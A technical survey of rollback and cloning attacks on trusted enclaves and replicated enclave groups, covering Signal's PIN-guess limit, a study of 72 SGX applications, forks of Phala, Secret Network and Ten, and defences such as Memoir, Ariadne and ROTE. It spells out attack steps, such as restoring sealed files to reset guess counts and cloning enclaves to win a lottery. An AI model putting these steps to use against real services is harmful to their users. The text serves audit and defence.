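# Rollback and forking attacks on replicated groups of trusted enclaves

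## How an operator can give an enclave two histories

A trusted enclave is a program or virtual machine whose memory the processor shields from all other software on the computer, and so from the people who run that computer. Firms use enclaves to handle health records, payments or AI model weights on rented cloud machines that they do not fully trust. The shield protects an enclave while it is running, but it does not protect the enclave's stored data once the power goes off or stop anyone from starting the same enclave a second time. In a rollback attack, the attacker restarts an enclave from an old copy of its data. In a forking attack, the attacker runs two copies of the enclave at the same time. Both attacks give the enclave two contradictory histories without changing its code or breaking its encryption.

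*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) presented the first system meant to fully prevent an operator from returning an enclave to an earlier state. The hardware still does not prevent such rollbacks. *Chimera* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as still possible and builds its own defence on one of the newer enclaves that wrap a whole virtual machine.

### What the processor protects, and from whom

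Intel's SGX protects a single process, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Papers usually call all of these trusted execution environments, or TEEs. Here, "enclave" refers to any of them. *RR*, by Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, describes the mechanism that enclaves share: the processor decrypts code and data as they enter the chip and encrypts changed data before it leaves, so only code inside the enclave handles the plain text.

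The adversary is the operator, meaning whoever controls the hosts, storage, network and scheduling. That could be a cloud company, a rogue employee, or the organisation that offers the service. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents the design of a recovery service for the messaging app Signal. One of the attackers the design accounts for is an insider at Signal who never touches the hardware but can start and stop machines at will and change the software on them.

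In the usual threat model, the operator can create and shut down enclaves at any moment, cut the power in the middle of an operation, delay, drop or alter any message, and copy, delete or replace anything on disk. The operator cannot read or alter a running enclave's memory or forge the hardware's signatures. Most authors also exclude side channels (working out secrets from timing or memory-access patterns), and many exclude attacks that need physical access to the chips. Denial of service is out of scope too because, as Parno and colleagues point out, the adversary could always turn off the computer.

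### Measurement, attestation and sealing

A remote customer needs evidence that the enclave is real. When a machine loads an enclave, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration. Intel (2016) describes SGX's measurement as a hash over a log of every step in building and initialising the enclave, so a different build of the program gives a different value. An attestation is a statement, signed with a hardware key, that an enclave with a given measurement runs on genuine hardware. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one.

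The customer then usually sends the enclave something, such as a decryption key. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is an Internet standards body's reference text on attestation. It describes a use case in which a company ships an encrypted machine-learning model to devices it does not control. The company's server sends a device the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. This step is called key release, and it will be important later.

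The enclave's memory disappears when the enclave stops. Anything that must survive a restart therefore has to go to a disk, and the operator controls the disk. Sealing is the answer to that: the enclave encrypts and authenticates its state before writing it out. On SGX the sealing key derives from a secret burned into the processor at the factory, together with an identity of the enclave. If the developer chooses the measurement as that identity, the same program on the same machine gets the same key back after a restart, and other programs and other machines do not. (The developer can also choose the identity of the program's signer, which lets new versions read old data.)

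Confidential virtual machines get their storage keys from an outside party. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes how the virtual machine generates a temporary key pair and puts a hash of the public key into its attestation statement. The outside party checks the statement and encrypts the storage keys to that public key, so only this virtual machine can decrypt them.

### Genuine but old

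Sealing keeps data secret because the operator lacks the key. It also protects integrity, because the encryption attaches a tag computed from the key and the data, and the tag no longer matches if the operator changes one bit. Sealing does not guarantee freshness, the property that stored state is the latest version rather than an older genuine one.

Suppose an enclave that keeps an account seals a balance of 100, pays out the whole sum, and then seals a balance of 0. Both files carry valid tags because the enclave made them with the right key. If the operator restarts the enclave and supplies the first file, the key decrypts it and the tag verifies. The first file contains no reference to the second, which did not exist when the first was sealed. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) makes the same point about cloud storage in general, where a provider can return a valid ciphertext that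 is not the newest one.

After a restart, an enclave cannot detect a rollback by comparing the state it is given with a hash of the latest state kept in its own memory. Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* that this memory is volatile, so the restart erases the hash too. The enclave needs a reference point that survives the restart and that the operator cannot reset to an earlier value, such as a monotonic counter, which anyone can raise but nobody can lower. Sommer and colleagues note that confidential virtual machines have nothing of this kind in their local hardware.

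Parno and colleagues warn against confusing a rollback with the older problem of message replay. In a replay, the adversary resends an old message to a recipient whose state has since advanced, and the recipient can recognise the repeat if it keeps a list of past messages. A rollback returns the recipient itself to an earlier state, along with its list. Sequence numbers in the enclave's own records therefore don't help, because they return to their earlier values along with the balance.

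State continuity is the guarantee that would rule all this out. In the formulation that Dinis and colleagues use, an enclave with state continuity never executes an operation from stale state, and never executes an operation with different inputs from the same state. The second condition is needed because an operator can violate it without presenting any stale state, as the next few paragraphs show.

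An enclave must also be able to restart, because machines crash. One that refused every restart would be safe but useless. In *Ariadne*, Strackx and Piessens therefore ask that after an interruption an enclave either recover from its last stored state or stop because it has detected tampering. This is hard because the enclave cannot distinguish an accidental power cut from a malicious one.

### Two ways out of the same state

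Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024), in *The Forking Way*, derive both attacks from one small model. An enclave E holds a state s. For each input i it computes a new state with a fixed function f and seals the result. Starting from s0, with inputs i1 and then i2, an honest run goes

s1 = f(s0, i1), then s2 = f(s1, i2).

In the account example, s0 is the balance of 100, i1 is "pay 100 to Alice" and i2 is "pay 100 to Bob". The honest enclave pays Alice and rejects Bob's payment because the balance in s1 is 0.

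For a rollback attack, the operator lets E process i1 and seal s1, and then stops it. On restart E asks the disk for its state, and the operator supplies s0. E now receives i2 and moves to

s1′ = f(s0, i2).

Bob gets his 100 as well.

In a cloning attack, the operator starts a second instance, E′, from the same program and the same s0, without stopping E. The operator feeds i1 to E and i2 to E′, and obtains s1 = f(s0, i1) from E and s1′ = f(s0, i2) from E′, the same two states as before. Neither instance loaded stale state, because s0 was the latest version when each loaded it. The operator broke the second clause of the definition, about different inputs from the same state.

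Since the outcome is the same, it is convenient to call both of them forking attacks: by either route, one enclave acquires two diverging histories. (Usage varies. Brandenburger and colleagues keep the word "forking" for the case with several instances, and observe that an operator limited to one instance at a time could still produce the effect by swapping different saved states in and out.)

A rollback needs stored state, so an enclave that stores nothing, or only a key that never changes, is immune to rollback. Cloning still works against such an enclave. Wilde and colleagues give the example of an enclave whose computation involves a random draw, where the operator launches many copies and keeps the result that suits best. A program can also have a good defence against rollback and none against cloning. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and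 colleagues (2026) found published designs that use monotonic counters but can still be cloned.

Briongos and colleagues also distinguish live cloning, which copies a running program and its memory, from non-live cloning, which copies only the code and the stored state. SGX blocks live cloning because the hardware ties each encrypted memory page to one enclave. But SGX does not limit how many enclaves with the same code a machine may run, so an operator can make a non-live clone just by launching the program again.

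### Why attestation exposes neither attack

Asking for a new attestation after every restart would not help a customer catch the operator. The attestation would still be valid, because the measurement covers the code and configuration at launch, and those are the same whether the enclave then loads s0 or s1.

Customers add a nonce, a random number that the enclave must include in the signed statement. This stops an operator from passing off last week's attestation as today's, but it shows only that the statement is recent, not that the enclave's state is current. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), a draft Internet standard, notes that a fresh nonce does not mean the other claims in the statement are newly collected, and that a software measurement would normally change only when the software does. "Freshness"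 in this field can therefore mean that the statement is recent or that the state is current, and a system can have the first without the second.

Cloning goes undetected for a similar reason. Two instances of one program on one machine have the same measurement, and Briongos and colleagues report that Intel acknowledges there is no mechanism to distinguish them. The instances also share a sealing key, so if a customer attests one and gives it a secret, which it then seals to disk, every clone on the machine can unseal that secret.

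On SGX, the clones must at least run on the same physical machine, because the sealing key depends on the processor. A confidential virtual machine that gets its storage keys from an external server has this limit only if the server enforces it. If the server checks only the measurement, a second copy on a different host can present an equally good attestation and receive the same keys. Sommer and colleagues therefore want the server to verify which instance may receive the keys and resume the stored state, as well as what code it runs.

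### Ten guesses at a PIN

The best-known example is a service that guards a secret with a short PIN. Signal runs one so that people who lose their phone can recover an encryption key. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, which a computer can try almost instantly, so the protection depends entirely on the enclave counting wrong guesses and permanently locking the record when the count reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is ten and the enclave seals its count to disk after each guess.

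The operator copies the sealed file while the count is 0. Then, posing as a client, the operator tries nine PINs, stops the enclave, puts the old file back and starts it again. The count is 0 once more. Each reset buys nine guesses, and after the last reset the operator can use the full ten. With k resets the total is

9k + 10.

With no resets, this is the intended limit of ten. At k = 1,110 it is exactly 10,000, and the operator has tried every PIN. If each round takes a minute, the whole search takes eighteen and a half hours, though finding the right PIN takes about half that on average. The operator could also use all ten guesses each round, since restoring the old file undoes a lockout too, but stopping at nine avoids lockouts that someone might notice.

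An operator can also give an enclave several histories by cloning it, without any restarts. In Signal's announcement, *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, jlund (2019) considers an operator who starts 1,000 replicas of the database, isolates them, and suppresses the messages that would lower the number of remaining guesses. Each replica then allows ten guesses, so the operator gets 10,000 in total.

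In both versions the enclave's code runs correctly on every single guess, and the limit fails anyway.

Signal's engineers responded by keeping the counts out of storage. Connell and colleagues describe a service that holds all its data in enclave memory and replicates it across several enclaves so that a crash doesn't lose it. The operator therefore has no data on disk to roll back, but the guess limit now depends on the enclaves staying in agreement over a network that the operator controls.

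### From one enclave to a group

Replication is decades older than enclaves, and most of its vocabulary was developed without malicious restarts in mind. Several computers, called the members of the group, each hold a copy of the same state and run a protocol to apply the same updates in the same order. Signal uses a protocol called Raft, in which the members elect a leader that proposes the updates.

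Such protocols differ in the failures they tolerate. A crash fault means that a member works correctly until it stops. A Byzantine fault means that a member may do anything, including giving conflicting answers to different members. In a network partition, the members still work, but failed connections split them into groups that cannot reach each other. Partitions happen by accident, but an operator who controls the network can also cause one at any time.

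To stay consistent through crashes and partitions, the group requires a quorum, a minimum number of members, usually a majority, that must answer before an operation counts as done. In a group of 2f + 1 members, a majority is f + 1. Two majorities add up to 2f + 2, one more than the number of members, so they must share at least one member. That member took part in the earlier operation and will reject a later one that contradicts it. During a partition, at most one side can assemble a majority, and the other side has to wait. So if jlund's 1,000 replicas all belong to one group with a fixed list of members, an isolated replica cannot complete a guess by itself.

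If members can be Byzantine, quorums must overlap in more members, because a single shared member might give false answers. Tolerating f Byzantine members classically requires 3f + 1 members, while tolerating f crashes requires only 2f + 1. Many systems run a crash-tolerant protocol inside enclaves, on the reasoning that if the hardware guarantees each member runs the right code, members can crash but not give false answers. This reasoning holds for members that keep no state outside the enclave, but Dinis and colleagues call it unsafe for members that do.

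However, the proof of overlap relies on what the shared member remembers. Suppose a group has three members, A, B and C, and a quorum of two, and each member seals its state to disk.

1. The operator cuts C off. A client submits an update X, A and B record it, and the operation counts as done.
2. The operator stops A and restarts it from a sealed copy that is older than X, then cuts off B and reconnects C.
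3. Another client submits an update Y that conflicts with X. Neither A nor C has any trace of X, so both accept Y, and that operation counts as done too.

Both quorums include A, which ran the correct code throughout and approved both updates. Liu and colleagues describe the same failure in leader elections, where a member that returns to a state from before its vote can vote again. Adding members does not prevent this as long as a simple majority suffices. In a group of 2f + 1, the operator can always pick two majorities that share only one member, so rolling back that member is enough at any group size.

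A group of enclaves has forked when two contradictory histories each have the support of a quorum, because a client on either side then receives every confirmation that the protocol requires. A single enclave with an old copy of the state does little harm if the other members outvote it or bring it up to date.

An operator may be able to achieve the same result without rolling back any member. Suppose the operator launches A′, B′ and C′ from the same program, and members recognise each other by attestation alone. The three accept each other as genuine and form their own group. Majorities still overlap within each group, but the proof does not cover two majorities from different groups. If the members seal their state, the second group can start from copies of the first group's files. If, like Signal's, they keep everything in memory, the second group starts empty and the operator has to transfer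 the data, most plausibly through the procedure for replacing failed machines. jlund points to this procedure as a weak spot, because an operator who can tell the other members to disregard a missing replica can keep guessing against the one left behind.

Briongos and colleagues note that even some services designed to prevent forks are vulnerable to cloning during their initial setup, unless a trusted administrator or a blockchain oversees it.

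## Working out which state needs protection

Defences against forking slow an enclave down or make it depend on other machines, and not every enclave needs them. To find out where a design needs them, an auditor can start by listing the enclave's state, which is everything it holds that can affect what it does next. Balances, guess counts and database records are obvious entries. The list should also include keys, the names of the other group members, random numbers the enclave has drawn, and the set of clients currently connected to it.

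For each entry, the auditor asks:

1. Is there a copy outside the enclave that the enclave would load after a restart?
2. What harm follows if the enclave starts from an old copy and repeats a step?
3. What harm follows if two instances hold this state at once and receive different inputs?

Copies outside the enclave include sealed files, external databases, backups, and anything one member sends to another when the operator replaces a machine. If no such copy exists, the auditor can skip the question about old copies but still has to answer the one about two instances.

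An enclave can safely repeat a step if the result is the same every time, such as decrypting a file with a key that never changes. Repeating a step does harm when someone outside the enclave remembers the first attempt, as the operator does in the PIN example.

The harm from a second instance depends on what the operator could do with it. The operator could send different customers to each instance, give each a different input, or run the same step on both and keep the better result. Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, point out that if an enclave rejects old state, an attack with clones works only if they run at the same time, between two updates of the stored state, because an instance that starts after the other has saved its state loads the new version. So the auditor should check how long an enclave works from a loaded state before it saves the next one. If it never saves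 state, the operator can start a clone at any time.

The program's version also needs protection. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) presents Keyfort, an enclave design for small connected devices. Keyfort has separate mechanisms against stale state, clones, and attackers who reinstall an old version of the program to exploit its known flaws. Its version tracking prevents two different versions from running together, but not two instances of the same version.

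### A survey of 72 applications

In a January 2026 study that extends *No Forking Way*, Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications for vulnerability to both attacks. They took the applications from two curated lists of SGX papers and projects. They left out libraries and frameworks because these are not enclaves that anyone could clone. They also left out projects without design documents. Of the 148 projects in the categories they considered, 55 had no proper documentation.

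They examined each design, starting from the paper that introduced it. According to the 2023 version, they also read the source code where they could get it. For rollback, they checked whether the application seals its state. They counted an application as vulnerable only if the attack let someone meaningfully exploit the enclave's state, so just taking a service offline did not count.

Fourteen of the 72 were open to cloning. Only six were open to rollback, going by the ratings in the study's table. The 14 divide up as follows:

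- Seven seal no state, so rollback does not apply to them.
- Four seal state without a monotonic counter, and are open to rollback as well.
- Three seal state and use a monotonic counter, which protects them from rollback only.

The first 11 of these have no protection against any kind of forking. Databases did worst, with nine of 14 open to cloning. By the study's criteria, none of the seven machine-learning systems was open to either attack.

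The overall figure of about one in five covers published SGX designs, not commercial services. Some ratings may be too generous, because more than half of the applications had no complete open-source implementation to check.

### What an operator does with a clone

Briongos and colleagues sort the 14 applications into three classes by what the operator gains, and work through one example of each.

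Five are databases that depend on data in the enclave's memory, such as Aria. Aria is a key-value store, which returns the latest value anyone has saved under a given name. Suppose two clients share customer records in Aria, and the operator starts two Aria enclaves and connects one client to each. Both clients attest their enclave successfully. The first client saves a customer's address, the second later saves a correction, and each receives a confirmation. When the first client looks up the customer, it gets the old address, because the correction went to the other enclave.

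Aria keeps a counter for every entry and a hash in enclave memory that covers all the counters, so the operator cannot replace an entry with an older version. But each clone has its own counters and a matching hash, so this check passes in every clone. Clients who trusted each other could detect the split by comparing what they had seen, but many service providers cannot ask their customers to do this.

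Seven applications seal state so that they can reload it, and a clone gives the operator several valid versions of that state to choose from. BI-SGX, for example, lets researchers run computations on private data that others have uploaded. The enclave seals each item, and an outside database files it under an index number. Originally the enclave did not seal the number with the item, so the operator could answer a request for one item with any other. Jangid and colleagues, who found this flaw, proposed taking the number from a monotonic counter and sealing it with the data.

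Briongos and Soriente implemented that repair and then forked the repaired version by running two instances on the same counter, which worked correctly throughout. Suppose the counter is at 7. The operator gives one item to the enclave and a different item to a clone. Each instance raises the counter by one, and the operator pauses whichever finishes first until the other has caught up. Both then read 9 from the counter and seal their items as number 9. When a researcher asks for item 9, the operator can supply either.

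Briongos and Soriente synchronised the two instances by hand, and suggest that a real attacker could use SGX-Step, an existing tool for interrupting enclaves at chosen points. The developers of BI-SGX agreed to take cloning into account in later releases. (One other design on the lists, Proof of Luck, does block clones with counters: it reserves every counter on the machine when it starts. That leaves none for any other application.)

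The remaining two applications hide which user sent which request. In PrivaTube, a video service, an enclave mixes encrypted requests from many viewers and passes them on, so that whoever runs the video server cannot tell who is watching what. The operator defeats this by starting a separate enclave for each viewer. Each enclave passes on only its own viewer's requests, so the operator sees which video each viewer fetches. An auditor who looked only at data would miss this attack, because every viewer gets the right video and no stored record is wrong. The set of connected clients therefore belongs on the list.

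### Enclaves attached to a blockchain

Eleven of the 72 applications rely on an outside trusted party to prevent forks, and for nine of them that party is a decentralised ledger. Using a blockchain does not guarantee protection, even though it is an ordered public record that no single operator can alter. Briongos and colleagues rated Phala, a blockchain platform that runs programs in enclaves, as protected because it relies on a ledger, but Wilde and colleagues examined it more closely and were able to fork it.

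Ruhr University Bochum's *When Trust Becomes a Vulnerability* describes for general readers a study of 29 systems that combine enclaves with blockchains. The researchers found four kinds of defence, each with gaps.

Some systems use enclaves that store nothing. An operator can still clone these to get a favourable random draw, or restart one copy repeatedly to do the same more slowly. This approach also doesn't suit a program that has to remember anything.

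Other systems rely on ephemeral identities, which are key pairs that each enclave creates at start and keeps only in memory, so two clones have different keys. An enclave must therefore enrol again after every restart. The keys help only if some party tracks which ones are valid and ties messages to them.

A third approach is to fix the set of clients and have them check the enclave's history among themselves. *What are TEE-based Blokchains?*, the researchers' own summary, notes that it is hard to handle clients who go offline or behave maliciously, and to let clients join or leave.

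The other systems use the blockchain to order the enclave's states. After a restart, an enclave can rebuild its state by replaying all past transactions. This prevents rollback if the enclave receives the complete history, and cloning if the chain cannot fork. Alternatively, the enclave can seal its state with the height (position in the chain) of the last block it processed. The sealed height helps only if someone compares it with the chain's current height.

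The choice among these defences depends mostly on what the underlying blockchain provides, and a system can easily be protected against rollback but not against cloning. Earlier work had noted that rollback cannot fork FastKitten, one of the 29 systems, but Wilde and colleagues forked it by cloning its enclave.

### Three forks in working systems

The researchers describe three more attacks in *Forking TEE-based Blockchains in the Wild*, all on systems in production or close to it.

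Ten runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain. In the design they studied, each node's enclave draws a random number, and the node with the lowest number publishes the next batch of transactions. Ethereum rejects a batch that builds on an outdated block, so rollback gains nothing. But an operator can clone the enclave, collect a number from every clone and submit the lowest. If m other enclaves draw once each and the operator runs k clones, the operator's chance of winning is

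k / (k + m).

Against nine other enclaves, a single enclave wins 10% of the time, nine clones win half the time, and 81 clones win 90% of the time.

In Phala, one enclave runs each program, and clients can query it free of charge without going through the blockchain. Suppose a program holds a value that is False until a transaction changes it to True. The operator clones the enclave and disconnects the clone from the blockchain before the transaction arrives. The clone still holds False, and the operator forwards clients' queries to it. Phala's enclaves send regular heartbeat messages, but only nodes called gatekeepers check them. An isolated enclave does not detect that it has stopped receiving messages from the others.

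The Secret Network also answers free queries. A client encrypts the query and a hash of the program's code but sends the program's address in plain text. An attacker on the route can therefore replace the address with that of another copy of the same program that holds different data. The code hash still matches and nothing binds the encrypted query to the original address, so the enclave decrypts the query and answers from the wrong copy.

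The attacks on Phala and the Secret Network both bypass the blockchain's protection by using queries that never reach the chain. An auditor therefore has to trace every route by which an answer can leave the enclave, including read-only ones.

### What the projects have fixed

The researchers notified all three projects on 10 July 2024. Phala is the only one with a documented fix. Phala's *Clarification on Worker Node Cloning Attacks* (April 2025) rated the problem as low severity, and said that it was limited to an older product and that Phala's standard client software already checks whether an enclave is in sync with the chain. It also argued that a random nonce in each query prevents the operator from fooling a client with an outdated response. The nonce does stop the operator from resending an old response, but an isolated clone can generate a new response from old state.

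On 17 May 2025 Phala changed its code to include the block height in every signed query response, as the researchers had suggested. A client can now detect a stale clone, but only if it compares this height with the chain's.

On 30 September 2025, Phala (2025) announced that it was shutting down all its SGX machines and moving to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. It was responding to WireTap, a physical attack that extracts SGX's attestation keys, not to cloning. The move does not by itself prevent cloning, because an operator may be able to clone confidential virtual machines too.

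The Secret Network acknowledged its flaw on 28 April 2025, and the researchers' page still lists the fix as pending. SCRT Labs' *Releases*, the notes for versions 1.21.6 to 1.25.0 of the network's software, mention no change that would bind a query to an address. Secret Network (2026) reports that the network switched to a "semi-permissioned" model after WireTap and similar attacks. Tighter control over who runs a node may keep some attackers out, but it does not repair the query format. A repair is also less certain now. According to *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade* (2026), the core developers planned to withdraw their support on 1 September 2026, and the upgrade was meant to let the community carry on without them.

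On 30 July 2024, Ten acknowledged the cloning attack as a potential attack vector and said it would act on it. *Go Ten*, the description that accompanies Ten Protocol's code, describes a network in which one type of node, the sequencer, produces all the batches. If the network now runs this way, it no longer has a lottery for an attacker to win. In the same description, each enclave generates its own signing key and includes the public half in its attestation, which would help to tell clones apart. But Ten's *Consensus Mechanism* still describes the older scheme with several competing nodes, and neither document is dated, so an auditor would have to inspect the running system to determine which design is in use.

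### Matching state to protection

Aria and PrivaTube show that an auditor still has to ask about clones when told that a system stores nothing. The table below gives the usual answers for common types of state. "Cloning" in the third column means that a second instance does harm even if the enclave always loads the latest version.

| State | Example | Open to | Property it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
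| Fixed key for repeatable steps | File decryption key | Neither | Secrecy and integrity |
| Stored value that limits or records actions | PIN guess count | Rollback and cloning | State continuity |
| Stored records numbered by a counter | BI-SGX | Cloning | One writer at a time |
| Data usable only until the enclave stops | Aria | Cloning | One instance for all clients |
| Random draw | Ten's lottery | Cloning or repeated restarts | One draw per participant per round |
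| Users hidden among one another | PrivaTube | Cloning | All users on one instance |
| Local copy of blockchain state | Phala | Rollback and cloning | Freshness that the client can check |
| Program version | Keyfort | Reinstalling an old version | A minimum version that nobody can lower |

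## Keeping the version number with counters, local and shared

On a single machine, an enclave can use a monotonic counter to recognise old state. Suppose the counter stands at 5. To save a new version, the enclave raises the counter to 6 and seals that number with the state. After a restart, it opens whatever file the operator supplies and reads the counter. The enclave continues if the file contains a 6 and stops if it contains a 5.

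This works in practice only if the counter is fast, lasts for years and is beyond the operator's control. Hardware counters have had problems with all three requirements.

### The limits of hardware counters

SGX originally came with a counter service. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reports that each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the processor model, and each read took 60 to 140 milliseconds. The counters are stored outside the processor, in the flash memory chip that also holds the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), and the counter memory becomes unusable after about 1.05 million writes. An enclave that saves its state every 250 milliseconds reaches that limit in three days, and one that saves once a minute does so in two years.

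Reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the BIOS battery deletes all the counters. An enclave must therefore never take a missing counter to mean that it is starting for the first time, or the operator could delete the counter and then supply any outdated file. After a reinstallation, the service also needs a connection to an Intel server to work. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) notes that SGX has dropped the service, so these limits are now mostly of historical interest.

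The usual alternative is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip found in many computers. Liu and colleagues report that a TPM counter takes roughly 97 milliseconds to increment and 35 to read, which allows about ten updates a second. TPM speeds evidently vary a lot, since Niu and colleagues needed only 12 milliseconds on their test machines to increment the counter and save a small state. A TPM's permanent memory also wears out after 0.3 to 1.4 million writes, which takes about eight to 39 hours at ten writes a second.

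Confidential virtual machines have no such counter. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Rollbaccine* that these machines run existing applications unchanged but do not protect their disks against rollback. Everything the application keeps on disk is therefore at risk, and the customer has to get a trustworthy version number from outside the enclave's own hardware.

### A crash between two writes

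Even with a perfect counter, the order of updates matters. Raising the counter and writing the file are separate operations on separate devices, and the power can fail between them. Suppose again that the counter is at 5 and the disk holds a file marked 5.

If the enclave raises the counter first, an ordinary power cut can lock it out:

1. The enclave raises the counter to 6.
2. The power fails before it writes the new file.
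3. After the restart, the newest file carries a 5 and the counter reads 6, so the enclave refuses to start.

The state is permanently lost even though nobody attacked the system. The enclave can't accept a file that is one version behind, because an operator who restores the previous version would produce exactly the same evidence.

If the enclave writes the file first, it survives the power cut, because the file marked 5 still matches the counter. But an operator can now cut the power on purpose. Take an account with a balance of 100:

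1. The enclave loads file 5 and receives the request "pay 1 to Alice". It writes a file marked 6 with a balance of 99. The operator cuts the power before the counter moves.
2. The enclave restarts from file 5 and receives "pay 100 to Bob". It writes another file marked 6, this time with a balance of 0, raises the counter to 6 and pays Bob.
3. The operator restarts the enclave once more and supplies the first file marked 6. The number matches, and the enclave has 99 left to spend.

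Niu and colleagues attribute the problem to the version number, which does not identify a single state. An operator can stop and restart an enclave at the right moments to collect several states with the same number.

Some designs leave a short window in which rollback is possible. Niu and colleagues describe ADAM-CS, which builds its counters on a set of TPMs and handles thousands of increments a second, but lets an operator roll back whatever the enclave did in about the last 10 milliseconds before a crash. That may be tolerable for a log of temperature readings, but not for a PIN guard that answers within those 10 milliseconds, since the operator could cut the power after every wrong guess.

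### Memoir and Ariadne

Memoir, the 2011 system by Parno and colleagues, closes the gap by recording which request comes next instead of how many have come so far. It keeps a hash of the whole history of requests in the TPM's permanent memory. If h is the hash of the history up to now and r is the next request, the new value is

h′ = H(h ‖ r),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two inputs are joined together. The enclave records h′ before it executes r. If the power then fails, the enclave restarts from its last sealed state, which includes h, and asks for the pending request. It checks that this request, hashed with h, gives h′, and executes it. The program has to be deterministic, meaning that the same state and the same request always give the same result, so that executing r twice does no harm. In the account example, once the hash commits the enclave to "pay 1 to Alice",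 the operator can't put Bob's payment in its place by restarting.

Every request requires a write to memory that wears out. A second version of Memoir therefore keeps the running hash in a TPM register that does not wear out but loses its contents without power. If the power fails, a backup supply gives the machine time to copy the hash to permanent memory. Niu and colleagues object that the backup supply costs extra and that the cloud provider controls it.

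Ariadne (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) reduces the wear instead. Like Memoir, it requires an enclave that has accepted an input to continue with that input or never advance. But it keeps a counter and stores the value in a balanced Gray code, where each step changes a single bit. In ordinary binary, going from 3 to 4 turns 011 into 100, which changes three bits. In a common Gray code, the same step turns 010 into 110. "Balanced" means that the changes are spread evenly over the bits, so no memory cell wears out long before the others. This makes the memory last longer, but each update still has to wait for the memory write to finish.

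### Two instances, one counter

According to Niu and colleagues, Memoir and Ariadne both prevent rollback and survive crashes, but neither prevents forks by itself. A counter check compares a file with a number, so it does not show how many enclaves have loaded the file.

Suppose the counter and the file are both at 5, and the operator starts two instances. Each loads the file, reads 5 from the counter and continues. The operator can then send all updates to the first instance and all queries to the second, its clone. The first instance raises the counter to 6 and records new payments, while the clone keeps answering from version 5 because nothing triggers it to read the counter again.

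The operator can also let the clone write. The counter then goes from 6 to 7, and the clone seals its own state with a 7. The clone's file is now the only one that matches the counter. It doesn't include the payments that the first instance recorded in version 6, so the account has lost them even though the counter never went down.

An enclave can catch this by checking that each increment returns the number it expects. The clone expects 6 and gets 7, so it stops. The check is only safe if the hardware raises the counter and returns the new value in one indivisible step. The attack on the repaired BI-SGX worked because both instances could raise the counter before either read it. To catch the stale queries as well, the clone would have to read the counter before each answer, which takes tens of milliseconds on a TPM.

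A TPM offers another defence against clones on a single machine. It has registers that a program can add to but cannot reset until the machine restarts. The first instance changes such a register when it starts, so a second instance can detect the first by checking whether the register has changed. This gives Memoir and Ariadne the additional protection they need against clones on the same machine. It does not protect against a clone on another host, which is a real possibility for confidential virtual machines that get their keys over the network.

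### ROTE: letting other machines remember

Matetic and colleagues observe that one processor cannot efficiently prevent rollback by itself, but that several processors can do it for one another. In their system, ROTE, each machine runs a small service enclave as its member of the group. Application enclaves use the member on their own machine through a library. Each member has its own counter and keeps the latest counters of all other members in memory. It also keeps a table of its local applications' counters and seals this table under its own counter, so a single number covers all the application counters on the machine.

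Suppose an application on machine A wants to save a new state, and A's own counter stands at 5.

1. **Increment.** The application asks A's member to raise its counter. The member does so in its table of applications, and then raises its own counter to 6.
2. **Signed counter.** A's member signs the 6 and sends it to the other members.
3. **Echoes.** Each of them records 6 as the latest counter for A and sends back an echo of what it received.
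4. **Returned echoes.** When A's member has echoes from a quorum, it verifies them and returns each echo to the member it came from.
5. **Final acknowledgements.** Each member checks that the returned echo is valid and answers with a final acknowledgement.
6. **Sealing.** With a quorum of acknowledgements, A's member accepts the new state and seals it. It then notifies the application, which seals its own state with its new counter.

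When a member restarts, its memory is empty and it has to find out whether its sealed file is current:

1. It agrees on new session keys (temporary keys for encrypted connections) with the other members. These replace the old keys, so an earlier instance on the same machine can no longer talk to the group.
2. It asks the operating system for its sealed state and reads the counter inside.
3. It asks the other members which counter they hold for it. They also send the counters they hold for everyone else, from which it rebuilds its own table.
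4. It takes the highest value reported for itself and compares it with the one in the file. Only if the two agree does it seal its state again and carry on.

An application that restarts follows a shorter version of this procedure. It gets its file from the operating system and asks the local member for its counter. Before answering, the member repeats the check with the group, because the operator might have connected the application to an abandoned instance that still holds old numbers.

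### What the second round prevents

Niu and colleagues explain that the update needs the extra round in steps 4 and 5, even though a quorum has already recorded the new counter, because members can restart and recover. Broadcast protocols that ignore recovery need only one round.

ROTE could go wrong if it stopped after the echoes. For example, take five machines, A to E, where A needs answers from three of the other four. All of them store 5 as A's counter value, and A is trying to move to 6.

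1. The operator lets A's message through to B only. B records the 6 and sends its echo. The operator restarts B, which rebuilds its table from C, D and E. They all hold a 5, so B now holds a 5 again.
2. The operator lets the message through to C, waits for the echo and restarts C, which learns the 5 from B, D and E.
3. The operator does the same to D.

Each restarted member also asks A, but the operator drops A's reply. A now has three echoes, so it would treat the update as done and release the result, although no other machine still holds the 6. The operator could then restart A from the file marked 5, and B, C and D would all confirm that 5 is the latest.

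The second round prevents this. When A returns the echoes, B, C and D have no record of having sent them and do not acknowledge, so the update never completes. A member sends a final acknowledgement only if it has kept the new value continuously since it sent its echo. All the echoes A counted arrived before the second round began, and all the acknowledgements came after, so a full quorum held the 6 at the same time between the two rounds. A member that restarts later will therefore find another member that still has it, provided that the group stays within the limits it was built for.

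### How many machines a group needs

ROTE tolerates up to f members with broken processors, whose reports the attacker controls, and up to u members that are unreachable at any one time because they are down, restarting or cut off. A restarting member counts as unreachable rather than broken because it recovers the current counters before it responds to any request. This prevents a rolled-back member from joining a second quorum and approving a contradictory update.

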